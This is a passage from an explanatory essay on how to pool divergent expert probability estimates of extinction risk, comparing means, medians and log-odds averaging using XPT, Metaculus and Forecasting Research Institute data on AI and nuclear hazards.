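Almost half the group thinks AI is as likely as not to kill everyone, yet AI's median estimate is lower than that of a hazard nobody considers serious. If one of the 51 sceptics changed sides, the median for AI would jump from 0.1% to 50%. Groups split this evenly are rare, but the superforecasters and the AI experts in the XPT differ enough that the median of a combined sample would depend heavily on how many of each the organisers recruited.

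Medians for separate hazards also don't have to add up to the median total, as in the XPT figures. In the earlier example of three people who agree on a total of 30% but blame different hazards, the medians add up to only 3%, even further off than the 9.9% from the geometric means of odds. Medians are therefore a poor basis for dividing a budget by risk, even if the ranking they give is fine.

The median also has smaller drawbacks. Readers can calculate a whole group's mean from its subgroups' means and sizes, but not its median, so they can't work out the XPT's overall medians from the published medians for superforecasters and experts. It also uses the data less efficiently. If log-odds followed a bell curve, the median of 88 answers would be only about as precise as the geometric mean of the odds from 56 answers.

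### Tests on questions with known answers

Because the theoretical arguments conflict, several people have compared the pooling rules on questions whose answers are now known. Satopää and colleagues tested them on forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, using squared error as the score. An extremized geometric mean of odds did best. The ordinary geometric mean of odds did worse than some of the more complicated formulas but consistently beat both the arithmetic mean and the median.

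*Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) tested recalibrating and averaging forecasts in different orders. Among models that treated all individuals alike, the best first recalibrated everyone's forecasts, to correct for general over- or underconfidence, and then averaged the results as log-odds. Its Brier score was 26.7% better than that of simple averaging, and it did better on 86% of the problems. Much of that gain may come from the recalibration, since the simple average was uncorrected. David Seaver's 1978 experiment, with 11 groups of four people answering 100 general-knowledge questions, found the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds about equally good, but the individual answers lay between 5% and 95%, where the two differ little.

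A forecaster who posts as Simon M ran the comparison that people cite most often in debates about extinction estimates. He took 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, pooled the users' forecasts by each rule, and scored the results. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters.

| Rule | Brier score, equal weights | Log loss, equal weights | Log loss, newer forecasts weighted more |
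|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.392 |

The order is the same in every column, but the gaps are small. The geometric mean of odds has a log loss of 0.409, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome a typical probability of 66.4%. The median's 0.417 corresponds to 65.9%, and the arithmetic mean's 0.438 to 64.5%. Weighting newer forecasts more heavily improved every rule's log loss by more than changing the rule did. With those weights, the arithmetic mean (0.392) beat the geometric mean of odds without them (0.409).

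Some of the advantage may also be specific to Metaculus, whose users tended to overestimate the chance that a question would resolve "yes". Only about 36% of questions did. In the same test, the unscaled geometric mean of probabilities did as well as or slightly better than the geometric mean of odds. It has no good theoretical justification, but it is always a little lower, which partly corrected the bias. Its advantage disappeared in later data. The geometric mean of odds is lower than the arithmetic mean when most answers are below 50%, so it probably benefited from the same bias.

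Sevilla repeated the comparison on 899 questions and added extremizing. With newer forecasts weighted more, the log loss was 0.370 for averaged log-odds and 0.392 for averaged probabilities. When he extremized each with an exponent fitted to the data, the losses were 0.350 and 0.355, which removed most of the difference. This suggests that averaged probabilities did worse mainly because they were not extreme enough. On 330 more recent questions, the log loss was 0.290 for averaged log-odds, 0.294 for the median and 0.310 for averaged probabilities, so log-odds and the median were closer together than before.

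Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, compared a larger collection of methods on three datasets, one about whether social-science findings would replicate and two from a forecasting programme funded by US intelligence. Most of their methods were weighted arithmetic means that gave more weight to people who showed signs of careful reasoning, such as engagement or willingness to change their minds. Most of these performed very similarly, and most beat both the simple average and the median. This fits the Metaculus result that weights matter more than the type of average. But Neyman and Roughgarden warn that, in the wider literature, the simple arithmetic mean often beats more sophisticated methods because those tend to fit past data too closely.

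### Where the tests stop

None of these tests covers the probabilities that people give for extinction. The Metaculus test allowed only whole-number forecasts from 1% to 99%, so it could not include answers such as 0.1% or one in a million. Within that range the rules rarely disagree by much. When Sevilla simulated groups of ten people whose answers mostly lay between 10% and 90%, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differed by no more than three percentage points, but for the invented AI answers they differ by a factor of about 50.

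Pooling methods could in principle be tested at lower probabilities. The test would need short-term questions on which people disagree as widely as in the invented AI set, where the mean is 5.0% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.11%. If 60 such questions all resolved "no", that would be strong evidence against the mean, because 60 events with a 5% chance each would all fail to happen only about 5% of the time. Showing that an estimate of 0.1% is too high would take about 3,000 questions, and showing the same for one in a million would take about three million.

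Even if a pooling rule did well on short-term questions with tiny probabilities, it might do badly on AI over 80 years. Those short-term questions are mostly like the lottery, where the low estimates come from people who know the usual rate and the high ones from people who don't. Nobody knows the usual rate for AI over 80 years. The evidence favours averaging log-odds or taking the median for ordinary forecasting questions, but it seems to me only weak support for doing so for extinction.

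### Weighting people by their record

Weights matter a lot in these tests, but it is hard to settle the ranking by giving more weight to people with better records. One difficulty, Hanea and colleagues explain, is that scores for probabilities of events are unstable, so measuring a person's skill takes many more test questions than it does for estimates of quantities such as prices.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters' short-run accuracy in the XPT had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. When weights have no correlation with the estimates, the weighted arithmetic mean equals the unweighted one, so weighting by accuracy would barely change the pooled risks or their order. The accuracy scores may also be a poor measure of skill at judging upheavals. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change, partly because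 many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

On AI alone, however, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred on four benchmarks, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. The largest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

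An analyst could treat each group's median for AI extinction by 2100 as one opinion and weight the two by those last figures, as with Ann and Ben. Equal weights on the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% give 1.7%, and weights of 79:21 give 2.4%. Both are above the median for nuclear extinction among specialists (0.55%) and superforecasters (0.074%), so the reweighting doesn't change which hazard comes first. The benchmark results are also closely related, so together they provide little more evidence than a single result would, and predicting how fast AI improves is a different skill from predicting whether it kills everyone.

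## Pooling when respondents hold opposed views of the world

People who disagree only because they have seen different evidence can settle the disagreement by sharing it. XPT participants debated for months and hardly anyone changed their mind, so most of their disagreement can't have come from evidence that only one side had.

The Forecasting Research Institute then studied the disagreement about AI separately, recruiting 22 people with strongly opposed views in April and May 2023. The 11 in the concerned group, all specialists, put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the 11 in the sceptical group, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the institute's follow-up work traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that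 go beyond AI.

Under Bayes' rule, such a gap can persist however long people discuss it. Suppose two people read the same research on AI and agree that it multiplies the odds of extinction by ten. If one starts at 1% and the other at 0.001%, they end at 9.2% and 0.01%. Neither has made a mistake, and their odds still differ by a factor of about 1,000.

The starting points depend on what people think AI resembles. Someone who thinks of the animals that died out after humans arrived will start high, and someone who thinks of earlier technologies, none of which killed everyone, will start low. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that comparisons people have tried, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, have no bearing on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. If they are right, more research of the same kind won't show which starting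 point was better.

### Two camps in one group

Suppose a group has a worried camp, where everyone puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 10%, and a sceptical camp, where everyone puts it at 0.01%.

| Share in the worried camp | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.0% | 0.17% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 0.33% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 6.0% | 0.67% | 10% |

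As the worried camp grows from 40% to 60% of the group, the mean rises by half and the geometric mean of odds rises fourfold. The median rises a thousandfold because it jumps from one camp's estimate to the other's. At an even split, the median falls between the two estimates and matches nobody's view.

If everyone in both camps also puts nuclear extinction at 0.3%, the change in membership affects the ranking more than the choice of rule does. When the worried camp makes up 40% of the group, AI ranks first under the mean, but nuclear war ranks first under the geometric mean of odds and the median. At 60%, AI ranks first under all three. The worried camp's share must exceed about 3% for AI to rank first under the mean, about 49% under the geometric mean of odds, and 50% under the median.

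By design, half of the institute's 22 participants were sceptics and half were concerned specialists. If all of them had given their group's figure, 0.12% for sceptics and 20% for concerned specialists, the mean and median would both have been 10.1% and the geometric mean of odds 1.7%. One more sceptic would have cut the median to 0.12%, and one more concerned specialist would have raised it to 20%.

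### What each rule assumes

The mean is right only if the weights reflect how likely each camp is to be right, and headcounts don't measure that. With 15 concerned specialists and 7 sceptics, the mean would have been 13.7%, although the risk from AI would have been the same. An analyst could instead give each camp equal weight, but then she has to decide how many camps there are. If she counts the invented sceptics as two camps because they hold their view for two unrelated reasons, the mean falls from 5.0% to 3.3% and the geometric mean of odds from 0.33% to 0.10%.

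Averaging log-odds is easiest to justify when people share a starting opinion and hold different evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a condition called *Evidence Pooling*, under which pooling people's updated opinions gives the same result as pooling their starting opinions and then updating on their combined evidence. Geometric pooling meets this condition if each person gives a probability for every fully specified state of the world, which no extinction survey asks for. The case for wanting the condition is also weaker here, because Elkin and Pettigrew motivate it with a group that shares one justified starting opinion, while the two camps share their evidence and differ in their starting opinions.

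Extremizing has even less support here because it corrects for unshared evidence, and the camps have little of that left after months of debate.

### Sevilla's guidance and the two ways to read the camps

In a short guide to choosing a pooling rule, Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds by default. He makes an exception for models whose assumptions can't all be true, and averages their probabilities instead. His example is a pair of forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, one assuming that it grows out of today's kind of language model and the other assuming that it comes from emulating a human brain. If some forecasters are badly calibrated outliers, he recommends removing them or, failing that, using the median. He also warns against trying several of these corrections and keeping the result one likes best.

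The guide therefore gives different advice depending on whether the camps' figures are judgements that weigh up all the arguments or the outputs of rival models. In the first case, sceptics have heard the worried camp's arguments, given them some weight and still arrived at a low number. Superforecasters are selected and often trained for this kind of weighing. Averaging the probabilities in that case would count the worried camp's arguments twice, once in the sceptics' figures and again in the worried camp's own.

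On the second reading, each figure follows from one view of the world, with little allowance for that view being wrong. The institute's own numbers provide a rough test. If the concerned view implies a 20% risk, a sceptic who gave it a 1% chance of being right would have to answer at least 0.2%. A sceptic who answered 0.12% could therefore have given it at most a 0.6% chance. The concerned group's 20% is much less restrictive, since that group could have given the sceptics' view a chance of up to 80%.

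So either the sceptics are more than 99% sure that the other side is wrong, or their figures leave out some of their doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that the chance of an error in the assessment itself often dominates when a risk is small and its consequences are huge. By that standard, an estimate is hard to defend as a considered judgement if it is far below the chance that one's whole approach is mistaken. This favours the view that the sceptics' figures leave out some doubt, and therefore favours the arithmetic mean. But a sceptic may have good reasons to be 99% sure, and someone who thinks the superforecasters have earned that confidence should average log-odds or give the superforecasters most of the weight.

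An analyst can also use both rules, averaging log-odds within each camp and probabilities across camps. The five invented AI answers from earlier divide into a worried pair (20% and 5%) and three sceptics (0.1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%). Averaging log-odds within the camps gives 10.3% and 0.005%. Averaging those two figures, weighted by the number of people in each camp, gives 4.1%, close to the plain mean of 5.0%. The choice of rule across camps affects the result far more than the choice within them, because most of the spread is between the camps.

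Sevilla gave similar advice to a reader who had fitted different probability distributions to the same data, obtained estimates of extinction risk that ranged over many orders of magnitude, and pooled them by the median. Sevilla saw the appeal of the median but preferred the mean. He took the spread to mean that most of the uncertainty came from the possibility of a very heavy tail, and he thought the priority was to rule that out. He would have reported both figures. The reader kept the median and suggested testing both methods on similar problems.

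### Publishing the whole spread

Bates argues against relying on a single figure. In one of his examples, a shop orders trousers to fit the average number of legs, which is slightly below two, and sells none. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* recommends preparing separate strategies for a high-risk world and a low-risk one. In the first, people might give up much of AI's economic benefit to prevent disaster. In the second, they might treat AI as they now treat natural pandemics, trusting countries not to take stupid risks and spending heavily only after an outbreak.

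Bates also wants more research into which world we live in. The self-described experts in his survey put the chance that an AI's damage grows until humanity permanently loses power at 75.9%, compared with 57.0% for all respondents. That question accounts for almost all of the difference between the experts' overall result and everyone's, which suggests that the most useful research would be on whether people could contain a misbehaving AI.

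When a group is split into camps, a chart of all the answers is the most informative thing to publish. Sevilla recommends giving the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and the number of forecasts, but percentiles can hide the split. When 40% of the invented group is worried, the three percentiles are 0.01%, 0.01% and 10%. A group of sceptics with a long tail of worriers could produce the same figures.

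A chart doesn't show which hazard to fund, though. In the discussion under *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, one critic argued that a funder eventually needs a single number for each bet. He suggested pooling the experts' answers to each question by log-odds, carrying the uncertainty around each pooled answer through the calculation, and taking the arithmetic mean at the end. Bates replied that acting on that mean still throws away the distribution.

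### Deciding under each view, or pooling first

For the failing institution, Ord preferred to calculate the expected lifespan under each expert's estimate and then combine the lifespans. For hazards, this means evaluating each programme under each camp's view. The AI and nuclear programmes from the earlier comparison would each cut their hazard's probability by 1% of its current value.

| View | Lives saved by the AI programme | Lives saved by the nuclear programme | Better programme |
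|---|---|---|---|
| Worried camp (AI 10%, nuclear 0.3%) | 8 million | 240,000 | AI |
| Sceptical camp (AI 0.01%, nuclear 0.3%) | 8,000 | 240,000 | Nuclear |
| Average, with 40% of the weight on the worried camp | 3.2 million | 240,000 | AI |

Averaging the lives saved gives the same choice as the arithmetic mean. If the camps vote on which programme to fund, nuclear war wins by 60 to 40, and it also wins under the median. Letting each camp decide before combining their views leaves open much the same question as pooling first, since somebody still has to choose how to combine their conclusions.

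Sevilla thinks the order should be the reverse. Turning each forecast into an expected value discards information, such as how uncertain that forecast was, that might have affected the pooled estimate. In principle, he says, an analyst should treat the forecasts as evidence about the event E and apply Bayes' rule:

P(E | p₁, …, pₙ) ∝ P(E) × P(p₁, …, pₙ | E)

The last factor is the probability of receiving this particular set of forecasts if E will happen. Nobody can write it down for AI extinction, because it depends on how each person arrived at a number and how much their information overlaps. The analyst therefore has to use a rule of thumb. That rule still approximates a single best probability, which is why Sevilla thinks it shouldn't depend on its later use.

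He does think the spread is useful for showing how far the pooled figure might move when new information arrives. Suppose the analyst gives the worried camp in the invented example a 40% chance of being right, so she funds the AI programme and expects to save 3.2 million lives. If she could find out which camp is right before choosing, she would switch to the nuclear programme whenever the sceptics were right, which would save about 139,000 more lives on average (0.6 × 232,000). If everyone had said 4.0% instead, the mean would be the same, but she would have no disagreement to resolve and so nothing to gain from finding out. The analyst can therefore choose a programme today using only the pooled figure, but she needs the spread to decide whether to do more research first.

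A lone high estimate may come from an insider, so a wide spread of estimates doesn't always mean the evidence is weak. Sevilla accepted this when a commenter gave the example of a senior official who sees a 90% chance of an unusual government policy that everyone else puts at 1%.

Ord came to think that the ideal method would calculate expected value over the whole distribution of estimates, rather than reduce them to one number at the start or treat each one separately. It might also model where experts' judgements come from. He added that this is too general to offer much guidance. If his method and Sevilla's both average probabilities and give the camps the same weights, they produce the same ranking of hazards by expected deaths, so the real dispute between Ord and Sevilla is whether to average probabilities or log-odds.

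### Keeping a range of probabilities

Some philosophers would keep the disagreement in the pooled result. Under *imprecise probability*, a group's opinion is a set of probabilities instead of one. The lowest is the group's *lower probability* and the highest is its *upper probability*. Following Peter Walley, Elkin and Pettigrew explain these as betting prices. If a bet pays £1 when an event happens, the lower probability is the most the group would pay for the bet and the upper probability is the least it would sell it for. Together, the two camps would buy such a bet on AI extinction for up to 0.01p, sell it for at least 10p, and not trade at prices in between.

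The philosopher Isaac Levi held that when people disagree, no weighted average of their opinions is the uniquely rational compromise, so the group should suspend judgement among all the weighted averages. For the invented group, these are all the numbers from 0.01% to 10%. Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss a smaller set that contains only the opinions people actually hold, here 0.01% and 10%. The smaller set preserves shared judgements that averaging loses, such as the judgement that two hazards are independent. If the worried camp gives 10% to each of two hazards, the sceptics give 0.01% to each, and both camps consider the hazards independent, an equal average gives 5.0% for each hazard and 0.5% for both together. Independence would require 0.25%, so the average implies that the hazards are linked.

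With both sets, the result always stays within the range of the members' opinions, and it is the same whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling. Elkin and Pettigrew find that none of the single-figure rules they compare has both properties. But one person can stretch the range almost without limit. Someone who knows how the group pools can submit an extreme answer and leave the group with a range such as 1% to 99%, and there is no accepted way yet to give such a person less weight.

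A range of estimates still allows a ranking if the same hazard comes first across the whole range. To check this, the analyst has to keep each person's answers together. Suppose the worried camp puts AI at 10% and nuclear war at 1%, while the sceptics put them at 0.01% and 0.001%. Both camps think AI is ten times as likely as nuclear war, so any weighted average of their probabilities puts AI first, even though the separate ranges for the two hazards overlap.

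A rough version of this test treats the XPT's superforecasters and each hazard's own specialists as two camps. For extinction by 2100, both camps put AI above nuclear war, so AI stays ahead however they are weighted. For catastrophe by 2100, the superforecasters put nuclear war first, at 4% against 2.13% for AI, but the specialists put AI first, at 12% against about 8% for nuclear war. AI then leads only if the specialists get more than about a third of the weight. This threshold is more useful than either ranking alone because it shows readers how much they would have to trust the specialists to rank AI first. It is only approximate, since different specialists gave the AI and nuclear estimates and medians aren't any one person's opinion.

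### Whether to use such numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would not base public policy on any of these figures, whatever the pooling method. They say a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways. The forecaster can use past frequencies, as insurers do for car accidents, or a trusted model, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. Without either, the forecaster can only offer a personal judgement backed by a good track record. They think forecasts of AI extinction can rely on none of these.

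Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about track records rests on a calculation about two forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under log loss, or a trillion under squared error, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score. If they answered the same questions, log loss would need only roughly 100,000 on the same assumptions, of which about 1,000 would have a true probability below 1%. That is still more than anyone has collected, but it is not impossible. Their other objection is harder to answer, because skill at forecasting rare events may not carry over to an event as unusual as human extinction.

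They also doubt that pooling helps, since most forecasters may share the same bias. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Pooling can't remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction. Future surveys could also show less disagreement even if no one has learned anything, because participants rewarded for predicting each other's answers may copy the published XPT medians.

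They also point out that common scoring rules reward a forecaster who is unsure between several probabilities for reporting the mean of them, though the median may better describe her "true belief". So a worried person's 10% might already be the arithmetic mean of many possibilities, most of them far lower. An analyst who pools such answers by the median would then be taking the median of people's means.

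Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This seems to miss their point, because they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and object only that these particular estimates are too poorly supported for policy. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), a product manager at Metaculus, argues that such probabilities can be useful for policy even when the event is rare, distant or unique. Hickman adds that numbers let people check who has been right about AI progress and can complement scenario planning.

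A reader commenting under the original essay pointed out that if the risk is unknowable, no one can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or would probably increase the risk, as the essay claims. The essay recommends policies that suit a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether a policy shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. Without that second condition, the sceptical camp's estimate in effect decides which policies are acceptable.

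Another commenter noted that the probability of a catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it, which complicates every ranking of hazards. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it, so a forecast that allows for this would be lower than one that doesn't. Cancelling the deflection because the forecast was low would be a mistake. Analysts can at least define a future without mitigation for climate change, but they can't easily do so for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Two camps may therefore give different figures partly because they assume different amounts of future safety work, and a hazard can rank low because people are expected to spend heavily on preventing it.
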